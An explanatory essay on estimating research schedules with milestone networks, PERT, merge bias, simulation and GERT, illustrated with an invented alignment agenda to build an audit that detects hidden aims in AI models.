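# Estimating how long an alignment research agenda will take by breaking it into milestones

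## What does it mean to time a research agenda by its milestones?

Milestone-based estimation forecasts how long a large piece of work will take. A planner lists the intermediate results the work needs, estimates how long each will take, notes which results depend on others, and calculates a finish date from these. The method grew out of missile and chemical plant projects in the late 1950s. *M-PERT* (Ballesteros-Pérez, 2017) lists medicine, exports and rural development among the method's later uses.

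Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend, and an agenda is a research programme aimed at one stated goal. One such goal might be an audit for hidden aims, which is an inspection that can tell whether a trained AI model is working towards something other than what it appears to be working towards. The time needed to invent such an audit is hard to estimate directly because there are no earlier inventions of the same kind to average over. Splitting the agenda into milestones helps because the pieces have more precedent. A researcher who can't estimate the whole may still have a sensible guess about how long it takes to build a set of test models.

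Suppose the audit needs five steps:

- A: find the units in which the model represents concepts.
- B: explain the model's computations in terms of those units. This has to wait for A.
- C: build test models with known hidden aims, so that researchers have an answer key to check detection methods against.
- D: show that detection carries over to cases nobody planted. This has to wait for C.
- E: combine B and D into an audit.

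### Milestones and networks

A milestone is an intermediate result that the agenda needs and whose completion somebody can check. The US Government Accountability Office's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) treats a milestone as a point in time that has no duration, uses no resources and should have clear conditions for completion. The years are spent on the work leading up to it.

In the Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958), planners complained that the milestones on the Navy's wall charts used words such as "evaluate" and "test", so the office and its contractors could disagree about when one had been reached. The planners wanted milestones that were "positive and tangible". Vague milestones are even more tempting in research. "Understand how the model represents concepts" will never have a completion date, because reasonable people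 can disagree forever about whether it has happened. A more testable milestone, which could be dated, is "A team that did not find the units can use them to predict, on new text, which concept the model is handling nine times in ten".

An activity network is a diagram of steps in which arrows show which steps must finish before others can start. The Navy drew the work as arrows and the milestones as circles, which conveys the same information. In the audit, arrows run from A to B, from C to D, and from both B and D to E. A and C can start today and run in parallel.

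Such a network can't contain loops, because no step may come before itself. But real research has many loops. For example, trying to explain a computation can reveal that the units from step A were the wrong ones. When several activities kept feeding back into one another, the Navy planners merged them into a single activity and estimated how long it would take. This works, but the merged step is large and the network doesn't show what happens inside it.

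The critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps. It sets the earliest date the whole project can finish, so GAO's *Ten Best Practices* advises managers to watch its steps most closely. A step off the critical path has slack, meaning it can run late by some amount without moving the end date.

### Can it be done, how long would it take, and does the goal need it?

A single box in the network raises all of these questions, and a duration answers only the middle one.

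Step D may be impossible. Perhaps no experiment on planted aims can show that a method catches unplanted ones, in which case the network as drawn has no finish date. Or D may be possible but take nine years. The goal might not need step B. If an audit can catch hidden aims without any account of the model's computations, the years for A and B drop out of the estimate, however hard those steps are. A forecaster who writes "B: three years" has assumed that B is both possible and necessary.

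The Navy planners saw both gaps. Their basic model assumed that every activity had to happen, but they noted that when two alternatives ran in parallel and success in one would end the other, the calculation should use the shorter time instead of the longer. They treated the possibility of failure more roughly. If all the experts expected a piece of research to succeed and it failed, the planners classed the failure as an "act of God", like wrecks and unusual strikes, and left it out of the estimate. If the experts disagreed, the pessimistic estimate was supposed to allow for a failure and a fresh start. In a parenthesis, they also offered an alternative "deserving serious consideration", which was to estimate the time assuming success and give a separate probability of success.

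For alignment, it is better to keep the chance that a step will succeed separate from the estimate of how long it will take. Polaris engineers could mostly assume that a motor would work in the end, but alignment researchers disagree about whether some of their steps can be done at all. Accounting for that disagreement with a longer pessimistic estimate hides it.

### Where PERT came from and how it works

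PERT is the best-known method for estimating a completion date from such a network. The Navy office in charge of Polaris, a submarine-launched ballistic missile, began developing it on 27 January 1958 with Lockheed and the consultants Booz, Allen & Hamilton. The name first stood for Program Evaluation Research Task and later for Program Evaluation and Review Technique. *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues, 1959) introduced it to the wider field of operations research.

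The Navy's planners listed the reasons that research is hard to schedule: the work is intellectual, it is new by definition, so there is little comparable experience to draw on, and its unpredictable results keep changing the plan. At about the same time, Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical Path Planning & Scheduling*, were drawing engineering projects at the chemical company DuPont as arrow diagrams. But DuPont built and maintained chemical plants, and its planners could work out durations from known quantities and production rates, as Mosaic Projects' *Understanding PERT* recounts. The Navy's planners could not, so their method had to include uncertainty in its estimates.

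It does so with a three-point estimate for each step, taken where possible from the people who will do the work or supervise it directly:

- $a$, the optimistic time, which good luck might approach but practically nothing would beat;
- $m$, the most likely time;
- $b$, the pessimistic time, which about one in a hundred similar activities would need.

From these PERT calculates a mean and a standard deviation (a measure of spread):

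$$\text{mean} = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{b - a}{6}.$$

The standard deviation comes from a rule of thumb that the range of a single-peaked distribution is roughly six standard deviations wide. For the mean, the planners saw that people's likely times were usually nearer the optimistic end than the pessimistic one, so taking $m$ as the average would make schedules too short. They modelled each duration with a beta distribution, a flexible curve with a single hump between two fixed ends, and found that its mean was close to $(a+4m+b)/6$. This is the same as starting at the likely time and moving a third of the way towards the midpoint of the range. The weight of a third depends on the choice of curve, and the Navy Special Projects Office said it chose the curve by intuition "because empirical evidence is lacking". It planned to leave the weight adjustable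 until it had data on real durations.

Then comes the step that, as Ballesteros-Pérez complains, project-management standards leave out. Find the path with the largest total of means. That total is the expected duration of the project. Square the standard deviations along the path to get variances, add those up, and take the square root for the standard deviation of the total. In eCampusOntario's *Advanced Scheduling Techniques*, a textbook chapter, this addition rests on the assumption that durations are independent, so that a slow step A tells you nothing about step B. Finally, treat the total as normally distributed (the bell curve), since sums of many independent quantities tend towards that shape. The chance of finishing by a date $X$ is the share of the bell curve below

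$$z = \frac{X - \text{expected duration}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

In the Navy's illustration, the final event was expected in week 92, with a standard deviation of about 6.2 weeks, but it was scheduled for week 82. The formula gave a 5% chance of meeting that schedule.

Admirers credited PERT with saving two years on Polaris, and by 1964 there were more than 1,000 books and articles about it. But according to Mosaic Projects, the Polaris programme made little use of PERT, and the programme's head, Admiral Raborn, used the publicity to manage outsiders. If that is right, the missile's success is very weak evidence that PERT's formulas forecast well.

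### The audit, worked through

The numbers below are invented. Nobody has measured these steps, and their only job is to show the arithmetic. Times are in years.

| Step | Waits for | Optimistic | Most likely | Pessimistic | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: find the units | – | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| B: explain computations | A | 1 | 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 1.17 |
| C: build test models | – | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
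| D: detection carries over | C | 1 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 1.33 |
| E: combine into an audit | B and D | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.42 |

Two paths lead to the audit, and the expected times on each add up to 7.25 years: 2.5 + 3.5 + 1.25 for A, B and E, and 3 + 3 + 1.25 for C, D and E. Adding the most likely times instead gives six years on either path, but under PERT the chance of finishing by then is only about 20%. The extra 1.25 years comes entirely from the pessimistic estimates, which are further from the most likely times than the optimistic ones are.

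PERT estimates the chance of finishing by year 8 from one path at a time. Along A, B and E the variances sum to about 2.23, so the standard deviation is 1.49 years and $z = 0.75/1.49 \approx 0.50$, which gives a 69% chance under a normal distribution. The other path has a slightly larger standard deviation, 1.55 years, and also gives 69%. This estimate is too high because the audit has to wait for whichever path is slower.

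Since the paths tie, both are critical and no step has slack. If A's mean slips by a year, the expected finish also slips by a year, to 8.25. If extra people shorten A by a year, the expected finish stays at 7.25, because C and D still take six years before E can start. On these numbers, a funder who spends more on finding the units gets an earlier result on units but no earlier audit. A network is useful for finding effects like this, which would hold even if every duration in the table were off by a third in the same direction.

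### Giving each step a rate

A three-point estimate includes a worst case, which can be an odd thing to specify for open-ended research. The alternative is to give each step a rate, the chance per year that it is completed, given that it is still open. A rate of 0.5 a year means roughly a 4% chance in any given month while the step stays open. Over a full year the chance is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or 39%, rather than 50%, because the step can be completed in a later month only if it wasn't completed in an earlier one. The average wait is one divided by the rate, here two years, though half of all such steps finish within about 1.4 years and a minority take much longer.

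Steps in a row are easy to handle, since average waits add. Five successive steps at 0.5 a year take 5 × 2 = 10 years on average. (This is a plain chain of five, unlike the audit, where no path has more than three.) What is the chance of getting through all five within five years? Imagine that the line of steps never ends, so that each success uncovers the next problem. The number of steps finished in five years then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of events that arrive at a constant rate, with an average of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The agenda needs that count to reach at least five:

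$$1 - e^{-2.5}\left(1 + 2.5 + \frac{2.5^2}{2} + \frac{2.5^3}{6} + \frac{2.5^4}{24}\right) \approx 0.11.$$

So the agenda has about an 11% chance of being finished within half the average time and about a 13% chance of being unfinished after fifteen years.

The choice of method has little effect on roughly when to expect an audit, but a large effect on the estimated chance of a long delay. Suppose each three-point estimate on the path through A, B and E is replaced with a rate that has the same mean, which is 0.4 a year for A, about 0.29 for B and 0.8 for E. The expected total is still 7.25 years, and the chance of finishing by year 8 only falls from 69% to 65%. But the chance of needing more than twelve years rises from less than one in a thousand to about one in seven.

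Neither the constant rate nor the three-point estimate is obviously right. With a rate of 0.4, step A has a 33% chance of being finished in its first year, which is too high if the work needs a year of building tools before anyone can try anything. The three-point estimate rules that out. But because its limit is six years, it also implies that if A is still open after five, it will be finished within one more. That is somewhat true of work that accumulates, like building the test models in step C, but not of waiting for an idea.

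If the rate is constant and the forecaster is sure of it, the average remaining wait for A after five years without success is still 2.5 years, the same as on the first day. But in research nobody is sure of the rate. Suppose a step's rate seems equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1 a year. The average wait is then six years, halfway between two and ten. Four years without success are about five times as likely under the slow rate as under the fast one, so after four such years the forecaster should put 83% on the slow rate, and the average remaining wait has grown to about 8.7 years.

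## How far does the standard PERT calculation understate a schedule?

For the invented audit, PERT gives an expected finish of 7.25 years and a 69% chance of finishing by year 8. Even if every three-point estimate in the table is right, these figures are too optimistic because they leave out the time step E spends waiting for the slower path. Including that time moves the expected finish to about 8.08 years and cuts the chance of finishing by year 8 to about 48%. Bad estimates for individual steps add further errors, which can be larger.

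### Waiting for the slowest path

Ballesteros-Pérez uses dice to explain the problem. Suppose the number of months a step takes is decided by rolling a die, which averages 3.5. If two such steps run in parallel and a third step needs both, the third has to wait for the higher of the two rolls, which averages 4.47. With ten parallel steps, there is an 84% chance that at least one takes six months. A planner who still writes down 3.5 underestimates the wait. This error is called merge bias, and it arises because a step with several predecessors must wait for the slowest of them.

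This bias can only make the calculated finish too early. The later of two paths' finish times is never earlier than either one, so its average can't be below either path's average. It equals the larger of those two averages only if the same path always finishes last. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, call the difference the Jensen gap, after Jensen's inequality.

When two paths have the same expected duration, the standard PERT calculation understates the expected time to finish both by half the average gap between their finish times. This is because the later finish is the midpoint of the two finish times plus half the gap, and the midpoint averages out to the expected duration. If the path durations are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the gap has a standard deviation of $\theta = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$ and an average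 size of about $0.80\,\theta$, so the understatement is about $0.40\,\theta$.

Charles Clark, one of PERT's inventors, covered the case of unequal paths. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave exact results for two normal variables and approximations for more. For two independent paths with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the expected later finish is

$$\mu_1\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\theta}\right) + \mu_2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_2-\mu_1}{\theta}\right) + \theta\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\theta}\right),$$

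where $\Phi$ is the share of the standard bell curve below a value and $\varphi$ is the height of the curve at that value. The first two terms average the two means, weighting each by the chance that its path finishes last. (Correlated durations change $\theta$.)

In the audit, the A–B and C–D paths each have a mean of 6 years, with variances of 2.06 and 2.22. So $\theta = \sqrt{4.28} \approx 2.07$, and the later path finishes, on average, after $6 + 2.07 \times 0.399 \approx 6.83$ years. Adding 1.25 years for E gives 8.08 years. Each path has a 50% chance of being done by year 6, so the chance that both are done by then is 25%.

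PERT also overstates the spread, because the later of two finish times varies less than either one. The standard deviation for the whole audit is about 1.28 years, against PERT's 1.49 or 1.55. For cautious dates, this partly offsets PERT's underestimate of the finish time. The date with a 90% chance of success is about year 9.2 under PERT and about year 9.7 after correction, a gap of half a year instead of 0.83 years.

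Slack reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. If C and D took five years on average instead of six, the extra wait would still be 0.42 years, and if they took four, it would be 0.18 years. So PERT's expected date is roughly right when one path is much longer than all the others, and too early otherwise.

A funder could therefore gain from shortening A. PERT showed no benefit only because it assumed that C and D always take six years. In about half of cases, C and D finish before A and B, and a faster A then brings the finish forward. Shortening A by a year, with the spreads unchanged, reduces the expected finish from 8.08 to 7.67 years, a gain of about 0.4 years.

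Adding parallel paths lengthens the expected wait. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the integral for the expected maximum of any number of independent normal variables. The table below applies it to paths like the audit's, each with a mean of 6 years and a standard deviation of 1.46 years.

| Parallel paths | Extra wait (standard deviations) | Extra wait (years) | Chance all are done by year 6 |
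|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.24 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.70 | 3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.73 | one in a million |

The average wait grows slowly after the first few paths, but the chance of meeting PERT's date falls sharply. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes a Coast Guard schedule for a new cutter in which 57 predecessors converged on one critical milestone. If each predecessor had a 99% chance of being on time, independently of the others, the milestone would have only a 56% chance. The Coast Guard had not run a risk analysis on that schedule.

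PERT's inventors knew about the bias. In their 1959 paper, they conceded that the expected times are "always too small" and cited Clark's unpublished work in a footnote (Ballesteros-Pérez, Larsen and González-Cruz, 2017, *Do projects really end late?*). By the time Clark published his solution, planners had already adopted the simpler calculation.

### Errors inside a single step

Merge bias would exist even if planners knew each step's mean and standard deviation exactly. In PERT, they estimate both from three guesses. In *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964), MacCrimmon and Ryavec separated the errors that come from assuming a beta distribution, from the formulas for the mean and standard deviation, and from the guesses.

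Later accounts of their results differ on the size of the errors. *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis* (Sullivan and Hayya, 1978) reports worst-case errors of 33% for the mean and 17% for the standard deviation, and less than 5% or 10% in realistic situations. Ballesteros-Pérez gives errors of 15% to 30% for both, some of which cancel out across steps.

PERT's worst errors can be worked out as shares of the range between the optimistic and pessimistic times. If the most likely time equals the optimistic one, PERT puts the mean a sixth of the way up the range. A nearly flat distribution fits the same three numbers, but its mean is halfway up, a third of the range higher. If almost every duration is instead very close to the most likely time, the true standard deviation is close to zero, but PERT still gives a sixth of the range, or 17%.

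A step's three estimates only loosely constrain its mean duration. Step D in the audit has estimates of 1, 2 and 9 years, and a single-peaked distribution between 1 and 9 years with its peak at 2 can have any mean from 1.5 to 5.5 years. PERT gets a mean of 3 years because it assumes one particular family of curves.

Within that family, the divisor of six does little harm. Ballesteros-Pérez cites a correction that multiplies each standard deviation by

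$$K = \sqrt{\frac{5}{7} + \frac{16}{7}\cdot\frac{(m-a)(b-m)}{(b-a)^2}}.$$

For the audit's steps, $K$ lies between 0.98 and 1.13, and applying it lengthens the extra wait at the merge from 0.83 to 0.86 years, which is too small a change to matter.

The formula for the mean can be much less accurate on other beta curves. Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, tested it on 78 of them and rated it among the poorest methods. The formula is exact when the two numbers that set a beta curve's shape add up to six, and it becomes less accurate as the sum moves away from six. One of the 78 curves has shape numbers 2 and 60, which put nearly all the probability near the bottom of the range. On a scale from 0 to 1, its true mean is 0.03, but PERT gives 0.18. PERT can therefore overestimate a single step as well as underestimate it.

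Keefer and Bodily recommended replacing the extremes and the most likely time with three points from inside the distribution:

$$\text{mean} = 0.63 \times \text{median} + 0.185 \times (\text{5th percentile} + \text{95th percentile}).$$

A step has a 5% chance of taking less time than its 5th percentile duration and a 5% chance of taking more than its 95th. Given exact inputs, the formula was off by about 0.02% on average, while PERT's error was over a thousand times larger.

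Errors in the inputs are a further reason to avoid formulas that rely on extreme values. According to *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters*, people can judge less extreme points more reliably than the ones PERT asks for. Trietsch and Baker cite the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who found that ranges people were 98% sure of contained the true value only about 70% of the time. PERT's pessimistic time is supposed to be exceeded once in a hundred cases, so its ranges also tend to be too narrow.

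If an estimator's ranges contain 70% of outcomes, and the outcomes are normally distributed, the real standard deviation is nearly three times the one PERT calculates. The extra wait at a merge is proportional to the standard deviations, so it nearly triples too. The 70% figure comes from judgements of uncertain quantities in general, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for research durations.

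### Checking estimates against past projects

A planner can correct for overconfidence without understanding its cause by comparing past estimates with actual times. Malcolm and his co-authors saw the need for this in 1959. Trietsch and Baker credit King (1971) with showing that historical ratios of actual to estimated times are useful for this correction, and they complain that PERT as people use it "remains uncalibrated to this day".

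A team can measure how far off its estimates are by dividing the actual duration of each finished step by its estimate. If these ratios average 1.5, the team's steps take 50% longer than it expects. For a new project, the team can multiply each estimate by ratios drawn from that history, which corrects the average and gives a realistic spread.

Trietsch and Baker studied nine projects that one manager had run in one organisation. If the manager had used PERT to set due dates at 90% confidence, eight of the nine projects would have missed them. When Trietsch and Baker set each project's date using the other projects' histories, eight of the nine would have met it. They compared the summed durations of all the activities, as if each project were a single chain, so merge bias played no part in PERT's failure. Most of the failure came from optimistic estimates.

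In a second family of five projects, optimism mattered less, but PERT's spread was far too small. Under PERT, three of the five projects had less than a 1% chance of finishing as early or as late as they did. Trietsch and Baker attribute this to PERT's assumption that the steps are independent.

None of their data sets showed a pessimistic bias. Some also left out early finishes. In the nine-project family, for example, no activity was recorded as finishing early, presumably because people who finish early tend to report finishing on time.

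An alignment team could start such a record now with its small milestones, such as building a set of test models. Including only finished steps would make the team's estimates look better than they were, because abandoned steps have no actual duration to divide by. And a good record on six-week tasks may be weak evidence about a step like D, which could take nine years.

### Long tails

Calibration also showed how widely real durations vary. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. In Trietsch and Baker's field data, it ranged from about 0.37 to above 2, with a median of about 1. They calculate that PERT's beta approach is a good approximation only up to 0.66, and 80% of their cases exceeded that.

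The ranges in the audit's estimates look too narrow by this standard. A, B and E have coefficients of 0.33, C has 0.22 and D has 0.44. If these are right, four of the five steps would be more predictable than the most predictable data set in the collection, even though the collection covers work such as house-building and the audit's steps all require inventing something.

Trietsch and Baker recommend the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. It rules out negative durations and has a long tail on the late side, and it fitted all their data once they had allowed for hidden early finishes. It suits work in which setbacks multiply. If a wrong concept doubles the time for an experiment and a tooling problem doubles it again, the experiment takes four times as long, rather than the three times it would take if the delays added. A sum of many positive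 durations also tends towards a lognormal distribution under mild conditions, which would explain why the curve fits both small tasks and whole projects.

If step B instead has a lognormal distribution with the same mean, 3.5 years, and a coefficient of variation of 1, it has an even chance of being done in about 2.5 years, sooner than PERT's most likely time of 3. But it has an 8% chance of taking more than eight years, which PERT treats as the limit, and a 1% chance of taking more than seventeen. If B is still unfinished after eight years, the median remaining time is 2.7 years, slightly longer than at the start, which is reasonable for a research problem that has gone unsolved for eight years.

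Ballesteros-Pérez argues that the choice of curve for each step hardly matters, because the sum of three or more steps quickly comes to resemble a bell curve whatever the individual curves look like. He is mostly right about the curves he compares, which have a known mean and standard deviation. The problem with PERT's curve is its small standard deviation.

A wider spread in step durations also makes merge bias worse. Steps with a constant completion rate, as in the earlier worked example, have a coefficient of variation of 1, which is the median in the field data. If A, B, C and D all have constant rates with the same means as before, the extra wait at the merge is 2.3 years instead of 0.83, and the expected total is 9.5 years. The chance that both paths are done by year 6 is 35%, higher than the 25% under normal curves, because long-tailed steps often finish quickly and occasionally take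 much longer than average.

It isn't obvious how to rank the errors. Trietsch and Baker call merge bias one of the "more minor" problems, while Goman and Pecerska (2020), in *Merge Event Bias in Project Evaluation Techniques*, call its effect decisive. Both can be right, because a planner who corrects the spreads but still follows a single path will leave out a much longer wait where paths merge than the original calculation did.

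### PERT's record

Trietsch and Baker found no evidence that anyone had validated PERT's calculation on field data. Researchers have instead mostly published demonstrations that it fails.

- Hartley and Wortham, in *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* (1966), described PERT's completion times as optimistic and added that it misidentifies critical paths. Sullivan and Hayya report that one of their examples had a bias of 172%. That can only be a share of PERT's own figure, so the true expected duration was about 2.7 times PERT's.
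- Klingel's *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* (1966) examined a real project with several parallel paths of similar length and large variances. PERT told the manager that the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor.
- Williams, in *PERT Completion Times Revisited* (2005), simulated simple examples from two well-regarded textbooks. Even these raised "serious questions" about whether PERT's estimates are useful.

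Sullivan and Hayya credit Fulkerson with a formula whose estimate of a project's expected duration is always closer than PERT's and never too high. *On the Expected Duration of PERT Type Networks* (1967) gives two improved estimates, which are still optimistic. Lindsey's formula, in *Notes on Combinatorial Mathematics* (1970), should be more accurate than Fulkerson's but can be too high or too low.

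The two years that PERT supposedly saved on Polaris don't refute these results. Even if the programme did rely on PERT, the saving reflects how well the method helped people manage the work, not how accurately it forecast the schedule. According to Ellwein's *A Study and Analysis of the Stochastic Model and Assumptions* (1966), that work involved 250 prime contractors and more than 9,000 subcontractors. The Defense Department came to require PERT from its major contractors, but the Air Force had commissioned MacCrimmon and Ryavec's analysis from the RAND Corporation because PERT's forecasts kept going wrong in the same direction.

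### What survives, and how simulation repairs the rest

PERT's defenders can concede most of this. IBM's manual, *PERT A Dynamic Project Planning and Control Method*, bases its case for the method largely on the diagram. Planners have to write down every event and how it relates to the others, which improves communication, exposes likely trouble spots and lets managers try out alternative decisions before making them. Practitioners still argue for the method. Smith (2026), *Approaches for Estimating Activity Durations*, follows his article *In Defense of PERT-PLUS*, published two months earlier.

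The defence holds for the diagram. Someone who draws the audit's network learns that E needs both B and D, even if the duration estimates are wrong. The defence is weaker for the critical path, which managers use to decide where to put people and money. If PERT identifies the wrong path, or treats one path as certain to finish last when another is nearly tied with it, the plan misleads managers about where to put those resources, and they lose time.

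Monte Carlo simulation, which Van Slyke proposed for these networks in 1963, uses the same diagram with a different calculation. The planner gives each step a distribution, and a computer draws one random duration for each. Suppose one run draws 2.1 years for A, 4.4 for B, 3.0 for C, 2.2 for D and 1.0 for E. A and B take 6.5 years, C and D take 5.2, and the audit finishes after 7.5. The computer repeats this, say, ten thousand times. The average finish time estimates the expected duration with merge bias included, and the share of runs that finish by year 8 estimates the chance of finishing by then. With the spreads in this example, the sampling error in the average is about five days.

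The runs also show how often each step was on the longest path, a share that planners call its criticality index. For the audit, the index would be about 50% for each of A, B, C and D. It would be 100% for E, although E has the smallest standard deviation of the five and would rarely cause a long delay. Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues warn about such cases. An index of 100% means that any delay to the step would delay the project, but the planner still has to consider how likely a delay is.

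In the 1960s the computing time for a simulation could be prohibitive, but a spreadsheet can now run one, and Trietsch and Baker regard merge bias as a solved problem for anyone who simulates. The other errors remain, because a simulation uses whatever distributions it is given. They cite NASA's International Space Station programme as a good example, since its schedulers based their simulations on extensive historical data on how long the work had taken. Alignment research has no such history for steps like B and D, so a simulation of the audit would calculate the wait at the merge precisely, but from untested estimates of the durations.

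## How can a schedule include failed attempts and alternative routes?

Simulation fixes PERT's arithmetic, but the PERT diagram still assumes that every step happens exactly once and succeeds. In research, a team might have to go back from step B of the audit to step A, give up on the agenda, or learn that the audit doesn't need B. Enlow and Pritsker (1969), in *Planning R & D Projects Using GERT*, blamed this assumption for PERT's poor fit with research. A PERT project has to take every path in its network, so the network can't include an alternative that might go unused or a return to earlier work.

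The Graphical Evaluation and Review Technique (GERT) removes the assumption that the project takes every arrow. It gives each arrow a duration and a probability that the project takes it.

### From PERT to GERT

Several people loosened PERT's assumptions within a few years of its publication. Freeman (1960), in *A Generalized Network Approach to Project Activity Sequencing*, let planners weigh time against technical performance and scarce resources. Eisner (1962), in *A Generalized Network Approach to the Planning and Scheduling of a Research Project*, added "decision boxes", points at which a research programme could continue by one of several procedures. He estimated the chance of each and ranked the programme's possible outcomes by likelihood. Elmaghraby (1964), in *An Algebra for the Analysis of Generalized Activity Networks*, gave rules for calculating with such networks, but these rules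 required every duration to be a fixed number.

Alan Pritsker came to this problem while studying the Apollo spacecraft countdown for NASA as a consultant to the RAND Corporation. In a countdown, engineers run a test and then continue, look for a fault or repeat the test, and each of these takes an uncertain amount of time. In *GERT*, Pritsker (1966) combined uncertain durations and uncertain paths in one calculation.

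### How GERT works

GERT calls the arrows branches and the circles nodes. A node is an event, such as a milestone, and it has a rule for when the project reaches it:

| Rule | The project reaches the node when | Time of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| AND | every incoming branch has finished | the latest finish |
| INCLUSIVE-OR | any incoming branch has finished | the earliest finish |
| EXCLUSIVE-OR | an incoming branch has finished, and only one can be taken at a time | that branch's finish |

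Each node also has a rule that sets whether the project starts all the outgoing branches or takes exactly one of them. If it takes one, the branches' probabilities add up to one.

A PERT network is a GERT network in which every node has the AND rule and the project starts every outgoing branch. Under the AND rule, the project reaches a node only after finishing every incoming branch, so it could never reach a node that a later step loops back to. Such a node needs the EXCLUSIVE-OR rule, which lets the project reach it once at the beginning and again after each failure.

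To calculate with these networks, Pritsker folded each branch's probability $p$ and duration $T$ into a single function:

$$w(s) = p\,M(s), \qquad M(s) = E\left[e^{sT}\right].$$

Here $E$ means the average over the possible values of $T$, and $s$ is a dummy variable with no physical meaning. $M$ is the moment-generating function of the duration, which stores its whole probability distribution in one formula. $M(0)$ is always 1, so $w(0)$ is the probability $p$. The slope of $M$ at $s = 0$ is the average duration. Engineers who study signal-flow graphs call the value on such an arrow its transmittance.

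Three rules then reduce a complicated network to a simple one:

- **Branches in a row multiply.** The project must take both, so their chances multiply. If their durations are independent, their moment-generating functions multiply too, because $e^{s(T_1+T_2)} = e^{sT_1}e^{sT_2}$.
- **Branches that are exclusive alternatives add.** The project takes one or the other, so the chance of arriving is the sum of the two chances.
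- **A loop divides.** Suppose a branch $w_b$ returns to the node it left, and a branch $w_a$ leads onwards. The project may go on immediately, or after one trip round the loop, or after two, and so on. These are exclusive alternatives, so they add up to

$$w_a + w_a w_b + w_a w_b^2 + \dots = \frac{w_a}{1-w_b}.$$

For networks with several overlapping loops, Pritsker used a general formula from signal-flow graph theory. It always reduces the network to one equivalent branch from start to finish, described by a function of $s$. The function's value at $s=0$ is the chance that the project ever reaches the finish. Dividing the function by that chance and taking the slope at $s=0$ gives the average time, counting only the cases in which the project reaches the finish.

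### A loop in the audit

In the audit, steps A and B together take 6 years on average. Suppose that 60% of attempts at B pass, 30% send the team back to A, and 10% end the agenda because the approach has failed. These percentages, like the durations, are invented.

If $M(s)$ is the moment-generating function for one round of A and B, the equivalent branch from the start to a successful B is

$$W(s) = \frac{0.6\,M(s)}{1 - 0.3\,M(s)}.$$

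At $s=0$ this is $0.6/0.7$, so the chance of eventual success is about 86%. The average time is

$$6 + \frac{0.3}{0.7}\times 6 = \frac{6}{0.7} \approx 8.6 \text{ years}.$$

Each round has a 70% chance of ending in either success or failure for the agenda, so the team needs an average of $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ rounds of 6 years each. The average is the same for agendas that succeed and agendas that fail, because in this model the number of rounds is independent of the outcome.

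The loop has a larger effect on the spread, raising the standard deviation of the combined time for A and B from 1.4 to 5.0 years. Nearly all of the increase comes from uncertainty about the number of rounds. About 9% of agendas need three or more rounds, which take 18 years or longer on average.

GERT reduces the loop to one large step, much as the Navy planners merged activities, but it calculates the step's duration from its parts and keeps the 14% chance of failure separate from the time.

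Pritsker pointed out that the chance of reaching a node by a given time is the chance of ever reaching it, multiplied by the chance of being on time if the project does reach it. In this example, 86% of agendas eventually complete B, and about 65% of those do so by year 8 if round lengths are normally distributed. The chance of having B by year 8 is therefore 56%.

Pritsker's exact method covers only networks built from EXCLUSIVE-OR nodes. Step E of the audit has to wait for both B and D, which requires an AND node, and Pritsker offered only approximations for those. The audit is small enough that the loop can be combined with Clark's formula for the later of two finish times. If the audit succeeds, the expected finish moves from 8.08 years to about 10.4, and the chance of having an audit by year 8 falls from 48% to 29%. Most larger networks would need a simulation.

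A simulation can also stop work that another failure has made pointless. In one of Pritsker's examples, three projects all had to succeed, but two continued after the third had failed. He called this unrealistic and suggested adding switches to the network. In the audit, a switch would stop C and D once the team gave up on B, which would save money without changing the chance of success.

### Second attempts differ from first attempts

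The loop formula assumes that the team starts each round with the same chances and the same durations. Enlow and Pritsker doubted that this could ever be true of research, since it would require researchers to forget their earlier work. They allowed a loop only where the problem had changed. In their example, a group sets out to make cars start in the Alaskan winter, then finds that the real problem is getting people from their housing to a factory. Its work on warming motor oil is of no use for planning public transport, so the group has to start again.

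In other cases they drew the attempts one after another, each as a separate set of branches with its own numbers. They expected later attempts at defining a problem to be shorter and more likely to succeed.

Suppose the audit team can retry A and B at most once, and that the tools and data from the first attempt shorten the retry to 3 years and raise its chance of success to 80%. The overall chance of success is then $0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 84\%$, and the average time to an outcome is $6 + 0.3 \times 3 = 6.9$ years, well below the loop's 8.6 years.

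But a failure can also be a sign that the problem is harder than expected. If the second attempt takes another 6 years and has only a 30% chance of success, the overall chance of success is 69% and the average time is 7.8 years. Enlow and Pritsker's expectation seems reasonable for work like building the test models in step C, where most failures are mistakes the team can fix. Step B might fail because the model's computations have no short explanation, so the pessimistic estimate looks at least as plausible there.

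### Alternative routes

Rework makes a schedule longer, while a second route to the same milestone makes it shorter and more likely to succeed. Suppose the audit could rely either on an explanation of the model's computations or on a detector trained directly on the test models. Each has a 40% chance of working, independently of the other, and separate teams try both at once. The chance that at least one works is

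$$1 - 0.6 \times 0.6 = 64\%.$$

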